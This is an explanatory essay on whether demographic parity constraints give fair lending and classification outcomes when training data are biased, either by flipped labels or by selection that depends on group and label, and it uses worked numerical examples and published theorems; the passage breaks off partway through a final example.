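# Can a demographic parity constraint on biased training data produce a fair outcome?

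## Demographic parity, biased samples and what would count as a fair outcome

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. If a bank lends to 50% of the applicants from one group, it should lend to 50% of the applicants from the other. Researchers in machine learning use the rule as a constraint on classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones into "accept" and "reject". The past cases are the training sample, and the people on whom the bank will later use the classifier are the population. When the sample misrepresents the population, the classifier tends to reproduce the distortion. Whether imposing parity corrects this depends on how the sample went wrong and on what one means by a fair outcome.

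### Parity and the parity gap

Write G for a person's group (A or B), X for the features that the classifier sees, such as income or education, and Y for the true label, with Y = 1 as the favourable one (the applicant would repay the loan). Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision. Demographic parity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides of the equation. A bank that accepts 50% of Group A and 35% of Group B has a gap of 15 percentage points. The true label Y does not appear in the equation, so parity constrains the share of each group that the bank accepts, but not which people it accepts.

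Most classifiers first compute a score, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and then accept everyone above a threshold. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) separates two versions of demographic parity for scores, weak parity, where the groups have the same average score, and strong parity, where they have the same distribution of scores. The parity gap for average scores is the absolute difference between the two groups' averages. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) use this version in *How to be fair?*, averaging the model's estimated probabilities over the members of each group in the dataset and subtracting one average from the other.

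Two groups can have the same average score and still be accepted at different rates. Suppose half of Group A scores 0.8 and half scores 0.2, while everyone in Group B scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of Group A and nobody from Group B. A theorem about average scores therefore does not automatically apply to yes/no decisions. Strong parity rules out the example above because it requires identical score distributions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that such distributions produce identical acceptance rates at every threshold.

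### A population without bias

An invented population illustrates the remaining definitions. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each. Half of each group has feature H and the other half has feature L, and the chance of a favourable label differs greatly between H and L.

| In each group | People | Truly positive | Truly negative | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature H | 500 | 400 | 100 | accept |
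| Feature L | 500 | 100 | 400 | reject |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is favourable. Here it is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, in each group.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one that the available features permit. It accepts a person when the probability of a favourable label, given that person's features and group, is above one half. Here it accepts people with H, whose probability is 80%, and rejects people with L, whose probability is 20%. It accepts 50% of each group and is right about 800 people in every 1,000. More data would not raise this accuracy, because the features don't distinguish the 100 negatives with H from the 400 positives with H.

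The invented population is a special case of the model in Blum and Stangl (2019), *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that the best classifier accepts the same fraction p of both groups and errs with the same probability η in both, which makes the base rate p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. With p = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the base rate is 0.5. They also let the best rule differ between the groups, because if one rule served everybody, a developer could learn it from Group A and ignore the damaged data on Group B. The invented population has a single rule only to keep the arithmetic short. Its developer does not know this and has to learn about Group B from Group B's data.

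One more criterion belongs here. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement for parity, requires that people whose true label is favourable have the same chance of acceptance in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Of the 500 true positives in each group, 400 have H, so the most accurate classifier accepts 80% of them in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. It also satisfies parity, for both decisions and scores. Since accuracy, parity and equal opportunity don't conflict on this population, any conflict that appears once the sample is biased is due to the bias.

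The agreement does depend on equal base rates. Suppose that only 300 members of Group B had H. The best classifier would then accept 30% of Group B and 50% of Group A, a gap of 20 points even without any bias. To close the gap, the bank would have to accept 200 people with L from Group B, reject 200 with H from Group A, or do some of each. Each change would reduce the number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average, or 120 in all, and overall accuracy would drop from 80% to 74%. Hardt and colleagues take this objection further, pointing out that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the true label is correlated with the group. Blum and Stangl avoid the problem by assuming equal base rates. They concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ widely between groups although the offences occur at similar rates.

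Even with equal base rates, parity alone does not ensure that the bank accepts the right people. Suppose the bank accepts everyone with H in Group A and everyone with L in Group B. It accepts 500 people from each group, so the parity gap is zero, but its decisions are correct for only 20% of Group B. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave similar examples to show that parity is insufficient by itself. This example violates equal opportunity, because the bank accepts 80% of the true positives in Group A and 20% of those in Group B. Hardt and colleagues observe that such a result can arise naturally when a developer has little or no training data on one group.

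### How developers impose the rule

A developer can act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model's outputs.

One option before training is to reweight the data. Kamiran and Calders weight each example by its group and label so that both groups have the same base rate in the weighted sample. Another option is to transform the features. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) explains that if the transformed features are statistically independent of the group, then so is anything a model computes from them, and any model trained on them therefore satisfies parity.

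During training, the developer changes what the algorithm minimises. In experiments that Favier and colleagues re-examine, Wick and colleagues added the square of the parity gap to the cost function. The algorithm then looks for a model with few errors and a small gap, and the weight on the extra term determines how much accuracy it trades for a smaller gap.

After training, the developer leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group, lowering it for the group with too few acceptances or raising it for the other. Hardt and colleagues developed this approach for their own criteria, but it also works for demographic parity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) studies the approach because it can be applied to any classifier already in production.

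Parity constraints applied during training and after it have the same ideal result. According to *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity on any given distribution applies a separate threshold for each group to the probability of a favourable label. Reweighting differs because it changes the distribution, and therefore those probabilities.

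Checking demographic parity requires measuring acceptance rates on some set of people. A developer who has only the training sample must measure them there. In Blum and Stangl's model, the learner likewise checks the constraint on the biased data.

### How a sample goes wrong

Suppose the sample represents Group A correctly and the bias affects only Group B. The bias can come from the labels or from how people were selected for the sample.

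Under label bias, everyone is in the sample and the features and group sizes are accurate, but some of the recorded labels Y are wrong in a way that depends on the group. Favier and colleagues cite a US health-care algorithm whose developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. The health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the recorded label understated how ill they were. Blum and Stangl study a one-sided form, in which a positive member of Group B has a fixed probability of appearing in the data as a negative and all other labels are correct.

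Selection bias means some people are less likely than others to enter the sample. The amount of harm depends on what causes the selection.

If selection into the sample depends only on group, the sample has too few members of Group B, but their mix of features and their base rate match those of Group B in the population. Estimates for Group B are noisier, but with enough data the best classifier for the sample is still the best for the population.

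Selection by group and features distorts the sample more. If a bank collects its Group B records mainly at branches in poor districts, low incomes will be too common among them, and the sample's overall base rate for Group B can be wrong. But the share of positives among Group B members with the same features is still correct, and a classifier has to learn that share. Pfohl and colleagues state the general condition with causal graphs. The most accurate model for the sample is also the most accurate for the population if, among people with identical model inputs, entry into the sample does not depend on the label.

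Selection by group and label breaks that condition. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Favier and colleagues use as their illustration, may be such a case. The tax administration chose whom to audit using a system that drew on a dataset based heavily on tips from citizens. People were plausibly more likely to report fraud by residents of other nationalities than the same fraud by Dutch nationals. Fraudulent non-Dutch residents would then be overrepresented in the data, and a model trained on it would overestimate that group's likelihood of fraud, even among people whose circumstances are otherwise identical.

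Two quantities describe this last kind of selection. The keep rate is the probability that a person of a given group and label stays in the sample, and β is the keep rate for Group B's positives. The selection ratio δ is a group's keep rate for positives divided by its keep rate for negatives. For Group A it is 1. In Blum and Stangl's basic model, all of Group B's negatives stay, so Group B's δ equals β. A sample that keeps 30% of Group B's positives and 60% of its negatives has δ = 0.5, and so does one that keeps half of the positives and all of the negatives. The two samples have the same proportions of positives and negatives within Group B and differ only in the number of people.

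### Two meanings of "fair"

Favier and colleagues distinguish two frameworks for fairness constraints. In the legal constraint framework, parity or a similar rule is an external requirement, and the developer looks for the most accurate model that obeys it. The six points of accuracy lost in the variant with 300 H-members are what the developer gives up to comply. There can be good reasons to work this way, and Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, include the existence of a regulation among the criteria for choosing a fairness rule.

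The best-known legal rule similar to demographic parity is the four-fifths rule in American employment regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Rates of 50% and 40% would just pass, with a parity gap of ten percentage points. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned a version of this rule into a mathematical constraint, while noting that disparate impact is not in itself illegal and that an employer can defend it by showing business necessity. The guidelines that contain the rule may not last. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, planned to rescind their interpretive parts, with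 final action projected for November. By October the proposal was with the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

This framework defines fairness as parity, so an outcome that satisfies parity is fair by definition. One can still ask whether parity on the sample carries over to the population, and how much accuracy is worth giving up for parity. The second question is about values, and the developer measures accuracy using the same labels or sample that may be biased.

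Favier and colleagues therefore propose the fair-world framework. It assumes a fair distribution, which is the joint distribution of features, groups and labels as it would be without the bias. Nobody observes this distribution, and the training sample comes from a version of it that some biasing process has changed. Under the framework, a model is fair if it is accurate on the fair distribution, and the fair outcome is the set of decisions that the Bayes-optimal classifier for that distribution would make. In the invented population, that classifier accepts H and rejects L in both groups.

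Parity is now a means to a fair outcome, and it can succeed or fail. To test it, one can distort the population in a known way, train a classifier on the result under a parity constraint, and check whether the classifier still accepts H and rejects L. A zero parity gap is not enough to show that the constraint worked. Favier and colleagues remark that, in the health-care case, equalising the rates could move the model further from the fair world if it changed the labels of the wrong patients. The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy also disappears, at least on the fair distribution, where the two are the same thing. Blum and Stangl had already worked with this aim in 2019, calling it recovery. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) share it in *ProbLog4Fairness*, where they train on biased data but want the lowest error "as if it were measured on the unbiased dataset".

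A weakness of the framework is that someone has to specify what the fair world looks like. Favier and colleagues consider two possibilities. Either the base rates are equal, or people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label whatever their group, an assumption they call "We're All Equal". The invented population meets both conditions, while the variant in which only 300 members of Group B have H meets only the second. A more basic objection comes from Pfohl and colleagues, who hold that fairness depends on how decisions affect people once a model is in use, and that even an accurate model can do harm and widen disparities. On this view, accuracy on a fair distribution is at best a part of fairness.

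The variant also shows that the fair acceptance rate depends on which world we consider fair. Suppose Group B has only 300 people with H because its schools were worse. One person will take the 300 as a fact about the population and call a 30% acceptance rate fair, while another will say that 500 would have had H without past discrimination, so the fair rate is 50%. Calculation cannot settle this disagreement. But once they agree on a fair distribution and on how the sample departs from it, whether parity restores the right decisions is a mathematical question.

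## The case that parity repairs biased labels

The case for parity is strongest when the groups have equal base rates in the fair distribution and the only fault in the data is that some of Group B's positives are labeled negative. The data then shows a difference between the groups that doesn't exist, and a model trained on it will reproduce that difference. Requiring equal acceptance rates removes the difference from the model's decisions.

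### The equal-rates worldview

The premise of equal base rates is a belief about the world, since nobody can check it against labels that may be wrong. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities on which a decision ought to rest, the "construct space", from the measurements available to the decision-maker, the "observed space". A college may want applicants with ability and grit, but it sees test scores and survey answers. One can believe that the measurements are faithful ("what you see is what you get"), or that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space ("we're all equal"), so that any large difference in the observed space comes from the way the qualities were measured. The paper gives the example of the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, where researchers found that questions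 worked differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability.

For labels, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines the second belief as the true label being statistically independent of the group, which means that the groups have equal base rates. The name "equal-rates worldview" is less confusing than "we're all equal", because Favier and colleagues use the latter for equal chances among people with the same features. The 2018 paper gives the example of reoffending. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high. If both groups actually reoffend equally often, a model that leads to longer sentences for one of them is hard to justify.

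Friedler and colleagues prove that under the "we're all equal" assumption, a parity rule prevents discrimination. They measure discrimination by dividing how far the whole process, from construct space to decision, moves the groups relative to each other by how much it distorts each group internally. If the groups start within a distance ε of each other and the rule leaves them within ε′ in the decisions, discrimination is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ, where δ is a small amount of noise that keeps the ratio defined. The bound holds because groups that start and end close together can't have moved far apart overall. The proof needs no assumption about how the measurements went wrong, so a developer can use the result without knowing who mislabelled whom, or how often. But the theorem only covers groups as wholes, so a lottery that accepted half of each group would also satisfy it.

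Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) make the same case without using distances in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*. Their Proposition 1 is that if biased historical labels give the groups different base rates, a model satisfying parity cannot reproduce that difference in its decisions. They contrast parity with equalized odds, which requires equal opportunity and also equal acceptance rates among the true negatives. A model that copies the historical labels exactly makes no errors when those labels are treated as the truth, so it satisfies equalized odds but repeats the full disparity, which parity forbids.

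Proposition 1 follows directly from the definition of parity. Its proof doesn't use the assumption that the labels are biased, and parity would also block a genuine difference between the groups. The reason for removing the difference has to come from the equal-rates worldview. The paper's experiments can't justify removing it, because they measure accuracy against the recorded labels. They do show that a parity penalty during training doesn't guarantee parity. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the labels differ by 19.5 percentage points between men and women, but the model's gap was only 1.6 points. On MEPS, a dataset on health-care use, the labels differ by 11.9 points and the model's gap was 12.6 points.

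### Why label bias leaves the parity gap alone

The argument so far gives equal rates. Whether parity also leads to the right decisions depends on what mislabelling does to the data. In the model that Favier and colleagues use, each label flips with a probability that depends only on the true label and the group. Write Ỹ for the recorded label, u for the probability that a positive in group g becomes a negative, and v for the probability that a negative becomes a positive. By their Theorem 5.1,

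P(Ỹ = 1 | x, g) = (1 − u) P(Y = 1 | x, g) + v P(Y = 0 | x, g),

while the joint distribution of features and groups stays as it was.

The recorded probability is thus a linear function of the true one, with slope 1 − u − v. If u and v add up to less than one, the slope is positive, so the bias shifts and compresses the scores within a group but keeps their order. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting such scores amounts to choosing a different threshold for each group. A parity constraint also works through group thresholds, so it is at least the right kind of correction.

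The unchanged features also settle what happens to the parity gap. The share of a group that a model accepts is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = Σₓ P(x | G = g) P(Ŷ = 1 | x, g),

and the recorded labels appear nowhere in it. A given model therefore has the same gap on the mislabelled data as in the population. The same is true of the gap in average scores. A developer who finds a gap of zero on a large biased dataset can expect a gap of zero in use. Ekanayake and colleagues make the same point in their Proposition 2, adding that mislabelling can distort criteria such as equal opportunity without limit, because those criteria refer to the label.

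Favier and colleagues conclude that if the fair distribution has equal base rates, any model that tries to minimise the gap in acceptance rates between groups will approach that distribution. They use this to explain why parity succeeded under label bias in a simulation by Wick and colleagues. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a model that rejects everyone also has a gap of zero. Parity narrows the choice to models with equal acceptance rates, and the developer still needs the recorded labels to choose among them. The labels can do this because their order within each group is intact.

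### Relabelling half of Group B's positives

The invented population again has 500 people with H and 500 with L in each group, but a random half of Group B's positives are now labeled negative. Group A's data stay correct.

| Group B | People | True positives | Recorded positives | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature H | 500 | 400 | 200 | 40% |
| Feature L | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10% |

Both shares are now below one half, so an unconstrained model rejects all of Group B. It still accepts Group A's 500 people with H, which makes the parity gap 50 points. The model looks good on the recorded data, where it agrees with 750 of Group B's 1,000 labels and 77.5% of all labels. Against the true labels, it is correct for only half of Group B and 65% of everyone.

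Under a parity constraint, the developer looks for the model with equal acceptance rates that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Accepting a person with H from Group B adds 0.2 recorded errors on average, because 60% of these people have a negative label and 40% a positive one. Rejecting a person with H from Group A adds 0.6, and accepting a person with L from Group B adds 0.8. The main ways to close the gap in acceptance rates compare as follows.

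| Change to the unconstrained model | Extra recorded errors | Correct decisions by the true labels, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept H in Group B | 100 | 1,600 |
| Reject H in Group A | 300 | 1,000 |
| Accept L in Group B | 400 | 1,000 |
| Accept everyone in both groups | 800 | 1,000 |

Of these changes, accepting Group B's people with H lowers accuracy on the recorded labels the least, and no mixture of them lowers it less. The model then accepts H and rejects L in both groups, which is the fair outcome. Its accuracy on the recorded labels falls from 77.5% to 72.5%, while its true accuracy rises from 65% to 80%. A developer with only the recorded data would see a five-point loss in exchange for fairness and could not observe the fifteen-point gain.

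### When scores vary continuously

The recovery is exact because nobody in the invented population has a probability between 20% and 80%. Suppose instead that the true probabilities vary smoothly and the two groups are the same size and alike in every respect. Let q be the probability that a positive member of Group B is labeled positive in the data, which was 0.5 in the example.

Take two people with the same true probability r, one from each group. Since the groups are alike and the bias keeps the order within Group B, the best model that satisfies parity either accepts both or rejects both. Accepting the one from Group A instead of rejecting that person changes the expected number of agreements with the recorded labels by 2r − 1. For the one from Group B the change is 2qr − 1. The sum is positive when

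r > 1/(1 + q).

With correct labels, q is 1 and the threshold is one half, as it should be. With q = 0.5, the threshold rises to two thirds in both groups, so the classifier wrongly rejects everyone with a true probability between one half and two thirds, including people in Group A, whose data are unbiased.

The parity model still does much better than the unconstrained model. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fair outcome then accepts half of each group and is right 75% of the time. The unconstrained model accepts half of Group A and nobody from Group B, and is right 62.5% of the time. The parity model accepts a third of each group and is right 72.2% of the time.

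The formula also shows where the worked example breaks down. People with H have r = 0.8, which is above 1/(1 + q) only while q is above 0.25. If the relabelling affects more than three quarters of Group B's positives, the cheapest way to satisfy parity is to reject everyone in both groups. (The larger Group A is compared with Group B, the more relabelling the repair can withstand, because rejecting Group A becomes more expensive.)

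Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove that the rise in both thresholds is general. They consider a firm that sees one numerical score per person and accepts everyone above a threshold, which may differ by group. The firm gains a fixed amount from each qualified person it accepts and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one. They assume that the density of scores among the qualified, divided by the density among the unqualified, always increases with the score, so people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. Base rates may differ between the groups. At every score, a member of Group B is at most as likely to be qualified as a member of Group A, and the mislabelling multiplies Group B's probability by q.

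Under these assumptions, a parity rule that the firm learns from the mislabelled data still satisfies parity on correct data. Both groups' thresholds are at least as high as they would be without the bias, and they rise as q falls. Without the constraint, only Group B's threshold would rise. The firm's payoff is never higher than under the parity rule it would have chosen with correct labels. Because that rule is the benchmark, the theorem establishes that rates remain equal despite mislabelling, but not that the decisions match a fair outcome.

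They also tested this on FICO credit scores, treating the data's repayment rates as the truth. Black borrowers made up 12% of the two groups compared and had a base rate of 34%, while white borrowers had a base rate of 76%. When the repayment rates of Black borrowers were understated, even by fairly small amounts, an unconstrained lender would have rejected all of them. This happened because a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender required a repayment probability of at least 10/11, or about 91%. Once the group's repayment rates are understated by a tenth, no recorded probability can exceed 90%. Parity prevented the exclusion and the gap stayed small, but the thresholds for both groups rose and the lender's total payoff fell.

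They obtained similar results on Adult and on a German credit dataset. There they trained models on many features and relabelled qualified women, or qualified people under 30, as unqualified. The parity gap hardly changed as they increased the bias. They then tried the opposite error on Adult, relabelling unqualified men as qualified. Parity held again, but the violation of equal opportunity grew steeply. In some runs on biased data, the constrained models were also more accurate than the unconstrained model, as in the worked example. But Liao and Naghizadeh had to treat the original labels as correct, and they concede that these datasets probably already contain biases.

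Parity does have a disadvantage in their model when Group B's base rate is low enough, because a small amount of mislabelling then moves that group's threshold more under parity than under equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl's results on label bias also favour equal opportunity.

### Errors in the features

The argument fails if the bias affects the features. Liao and Naghizadeh show that parity generally fails to hold when the training data mismeasure Group B's scores. In a simulation with 100,000 people, they lowered the average recorded score of Group B's qualified members and left all other scores unchanged. Models trained to satisfy parity on these data violated it on correct data, and at low levels of error Group B's threshold even fell.

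Suppose, for example, that a bank's old records understate every score in Group B by five points, and the bank learns that thresholds of 60 for Group A and 55 for Group B give equal acceptance rates. If it then starts to measure scores correctly, the threshold of 55 also admits people whose old scores would have been between 50 and 55, and the bank accepts too many people from Group B. Liao and Naghizadeh likewise test their rules on correct scores. A bank that kept understating the scores would keep equal rates, because new applicants' scores would contain the same error as its records.

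### When the true base rates differ

The most common objection to parity is that base rates may really differ. Friedler and colleagues themselves note that if two groups differ in ability and biased measurement exaggerates the difference, a parity rule removes the real difference along with the exaggeration. Members of the more able group then receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) adds that this may discriminate against qualified candidates.

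In the variant where only 300 members of Group B have H, half of Group B's positives are relabelled as before. The recorded shares are again 40% for H and 10% for L, so the unconstrained model rejects all of Group B, and its gap is 50 points. The fair gap is 20 points, but parity requires a gap of zero. The option that loses the least accuracy on the recorded labels is to accept Group B's 300 people with H and only 300 of the 500 in Group A. This denies loans to 200 people in Group A who each have an 80% chance of repaying. The parity model is right about 74% of people, compared with 71% for the unconstrained model and 80% for the fair outcome, so here parity overcorrects but still does more good than harm. If the mislabelling were mild enough, parity would do more harm than good, since without any bias it only reduces accuracy.

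Equal base rates are not quite enough either. Suppose 750 people in Group B have a 60% chance of a favourable label and the other 250 have a 20% chance. The base rate is 50%, the same as Group A's, but the most accurate classifier accepts 75% of Group B and 50% of Group A. A parity constraint on decisions would close this gap, even though it is part of the fair outcome. Friedler and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the groups' whole distributions are alike, which is a stronger assumption than equal base rates.

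Defenders of parity can reply that it may be justified even if base rates differ between groups. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from factors outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. They hold that the mathematics is the same on both readings.

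Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object to merging the two. They distinguish people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed, and call the influences that come between potential and ability "life's bias". They borrow an example from Reuben Binns, in which credit histories show women repaying less often than men. Lenders may have let men delay their payments without recording it against them, in which case the records mislead about who can repay. Or women may more often be single parents and find it harder to repay, in which case the records are accurate and any injustice lies in the circumstances.

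Hertweck and colleagues consider the rule that one should use parity exactly when the groups have equal potential and either mismeasurement or unjust circumstances have produced a difference between them. They find two counterexamples and reject it as a general rule, concluding that knowing a difference is unjust isn't enough to determine whether parity is the right response.

The argument from label bias applies to the lenient lenders, provided that their leniency distorts only the labels. It doesn't apply to unequal schooling, which changes the features. The 200 people in the variant who would have had H with better schools now have L, like 500 others in Group B, so no model can pick them out, and the parity model with the lowest loss accepts none of them. One may still want equal rates as a matter of policy. Dwork and colleagues describe a form of affirmative action that treats the strongest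 members of one group as comparable to the strongest members of the other, on the ground that existing measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop. That argument supports accepting the top of each group and doesn't depend on any error in the labels.

### Equal rates and the wrong people

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) presents two objections to demographic parity. The first, which concerns base rates, is that parity is too strong, and the second is that it is too weak. The standard evidence for the second is three examples from Dwork and colleagues, who grant that parity looks desirable in some cases.

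In one example from Dwork and colleagues, the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation unaware of this selects for talent by choosing people with a background in economics. It can accept the same share of both groups and still choose the less talented members of the minority. Dwork and colleagues attribute this mistake to ignoring group membership. A model that takes group membership into account and learns from the minority's own records can avoid it, because random mislabelling would still leave the minority's engineers with better records than its financiers.

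In another example, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify rejecting the group later. In a milder version, a firm whose auditors count interviews invites enough minority candidates but takes little care to invite the best ones. Friedler and colleagues answer that we should examine the final decision, about whom to hire, because the disparity shows up there. This addresses the interview case but not the employer who deliberately hires unqualified candidates.

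A better answer here is that the developer pursues accuracy as well as parity. In the worked example, accepting Group B's people with L instead of those with H would also satisfy parity, but it would add 400 recorded errors instead of 100. Parity is a weak test for an auditor who sees only acceptance rates, but it works better as a constraint on a developer who is honestly trying to predict the labels.

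That answer relies on the labels to rank Group B's members correctly, and so assumes that the chance of mislabelling depends only on the true label and the group. Favier and colleagues accept that reality may not fit their model perfectly. Suppose that whoever kept the records especially distrusted successful members of Group B, and relabelled as negative 90% of the positives with H but none of those with L. The recorded share of positives would be 8% for H and 20% for L. Any model that used these labels to choose half of Group B would choose the wrong half, but its parity gap would still be zero.

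The remaining example is about subgroups. An advertiser shows a product to members of a minority who are likely to want it and to members of the majority who are very unlikely to want it. The exposure rates are equal, but almost everyone who clicks belongs to the minority, so a click reveals the person's group. Parity for a group does not imply parity for its subgroups, and the argument from label bias does not solve this problem. If the mislabelling affected only Group B members in one district, a bank could meet its parity target without accepting anyone who lives there.

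## The case that parity misses the fair outcome when the sample was selected

Mislabelling leaves everyone in the sample, so a model has the same parity gap on mislabelled data as in the population. But if selection removes more of Group B's positives than of its negatives, it disproportionately removes people with the features that positives tend to have, and a model's acceptance rate for Group B on the sample differs from its rate in the population. The fair classifier can then have a parity gap on the sample although it has none in the population, and a developer who requires a gap of zero on the sample has to choose a different classifier.

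Blum and Stangl distinguish two ways a constraint can fail on biased data. The fair classifier may violate the constraint when the developer checks it on that data, or it may satisfy the constraint but fit the data less well than a worse classifier that also satisfies it. Under label bias, only the second failure was possible with parity, and the risk was small unless the mislabelling was severe. Under selection bias, the fair classifier violates parity on the biased data, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

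### How selection changes the odds

Favier and colleagues assume that a person's chance of staying in the sample depends only on the group and the true label. Write Pₛ for probabilities in the sample and P for probabilities in the population. For a person with features x in group g, Bayes' theorem gives

Pₛ(Y = y | x, g) = P(kept | y, g) · P(Y = y | x, g) / P(kept | x, g).

Dividing this equation for y = 1 by the same equation for y = 0 cancels the denominator and leaves the ratio of the two keep rates, which is the selection ratio δ. The result is their Theorem 5.2:

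Pₛ(Y = 1 | x, g) / Pₛ(Y = 0 | x, g) = δ · P(Y = 1 | x, g) / P(Y = 0 | x, g).

Each fraction is an odds, the number of positives for every negative. Selection multiplies the odds by δ whatever a person's features are, and by the same argument it multiplies the whole group's odds by δ.

In the invented population, the true odds are 4 for people with H and 1/4 for people with L. Suppose Group A's data are complete, but the sample keeps half of Group B's positives (β = 1/2) and all of its negatives, so δ = 1/2.

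| Group B | People in the population | Positives in the sample | Negatives in the sample | Share positive in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature H | 500 | 200 | 100 | 66.7% |
| Feature L | 500 | 50 | 400 | 11.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 33.3% |

In Group B, the odds of being positive fall from 4 to 2 for H, from 1/4 to 1/8 for L, and from 1 to 1/2 overall. Group B now looks much less creditworthy than Group A. But the odds are still above 1 for H and below 1 for L, so an unconstrained model accepts H and rejects L in both groups, which is the fair outcome.

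Multiplying the odds by δ doesn't change anyone's rank within the group, so group thresholds can undo the selection, as they could undo label bias. A developer who knew δ could always reach the fair outcome by setting Group B's threshold at δ/(1 + δ), or one third in this case, because that is the sample probability that corresponds to a true probability of one half. But a parity constraint sets the thresholds by comparing acceptance rates on the sample, and selection has distorted those rates.

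### The fair model's gap on the sample

Half of Group B has H in the population, but only 300 of the 750 people sampled from Group B do. The fair classifier accepts 40% of Group B's sample and 50% of Group A's. The fair scores, 0.8 for H and 0.2 for L, average 0.44 over Group B's sample and 0.50 over Group A's.

Theorem 6.4 of Favier and colleagues establishes that such a shift is unavoidable. Let s be a person's probability of a favourable label in the sample and r the true probability. Solving Theorem 5.2 for r gives

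r = f(s) = s / (δ + (1 − δ)s).

(At this point in their proof, the paper prints δ upside down, with the keep rate of the negatives on top. The rest of the argument works only with the definition used here.)

For δ below 1, the graph of f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function's values is never more than the function's value at the average. Now take averages over Group B's sample. The average of f(s) is the average fair score, as a developer would measure it there. The average of s is the group's base rate in the sample, and f converts that into the true base rate, because Theorem 5.2 also holds for the whole group. Jensen's inequality therefore becomes

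average fair score on the sample ≤ true base rate, if δ < 1.

In the example, the weighted average of f(2/3) = 0.8 and f(1/9) = 0.2 is 0.44, while f(1/3) = 0.5. If δ is above 1, the graph of f bends upwards and the inequality reverses.

The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. A person with true probability r stays in the sample with a probability proportional to 1 − (1 − δ)r. Weighting the fair scores accordingly puts their average at

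b − (1 − δ)V / (1 − (1 − δ)b),

where b is the group's true base rate and V is the variance of the true probabilities within the group. With b = 0.5, V = 0.09 and δ = 1/2, the average is 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. The shift grows as the selection gets more severe, and also as the features get better at separating positives from negatives. So a bank with excellent data on its applicants will see a larger gap in its fair model than a bank with poor data.

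Theorem 6.5 covers the case where the true base rates are equal and selection works against the positives in one group (δ ≤ 1) but not in the other (δ ≥ 1), with at least one of the two ratios different from 1. The first group's average fair score then falls below the shared base rate, the second group's rises above it, or both. The fair model's parity gap on the sample therefore does not approach zero as the sample grows.

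The exception is a group whose features carry no information about the label. Everyone in such a group has the same true probability, so V is zero and removing positives leaves the average unchanged. This exception has little practical value, because a classifier can do no better than accept or reject the whole group.

In a later discussion of the theorem, Favier and colleagues write that after selection the fair distribution "never satisfies demographic parity" on the available data. That is slightly too strong, even when the features are informative. If both groups lose half of their positives and are otherwise identical, the true probabilities in the remaining data average 0.44 for each group, and the gap is zero. But a gap can appear even when selection treats both groups equally. Suppose the features predict less well in Group B, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8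 and 0.2. After both groups lose half of their positives, the average is 0.44 for Group A and 0.493 for Group B, so the fair model has a gap of about five percentage points.

The theorems concern average scores, but a simpler argument covers yes/no decisions. A classifier that accepts the higher-scoring members of Group B accepts people who are more likely to be positive than those it rejects. If selection removes positives from Group B, it removes a larger share of the people the classifier would accept than of those it would reject, so Group B's acceptance rate is lower in the sample than in the population. This is true of any such classifier, including one that satisfies parity on the sample. A bank that accepts equal shares of both groups in such a sample will therefore accept a larger share of Group B than of Group A when it applies the model to the population.

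### Half of Group B's positives missing

The unconstrained model is already right, so a parity constraint can only make it worse. The developer sees that it accepts 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B, and looks for the easiest way to close the gap.

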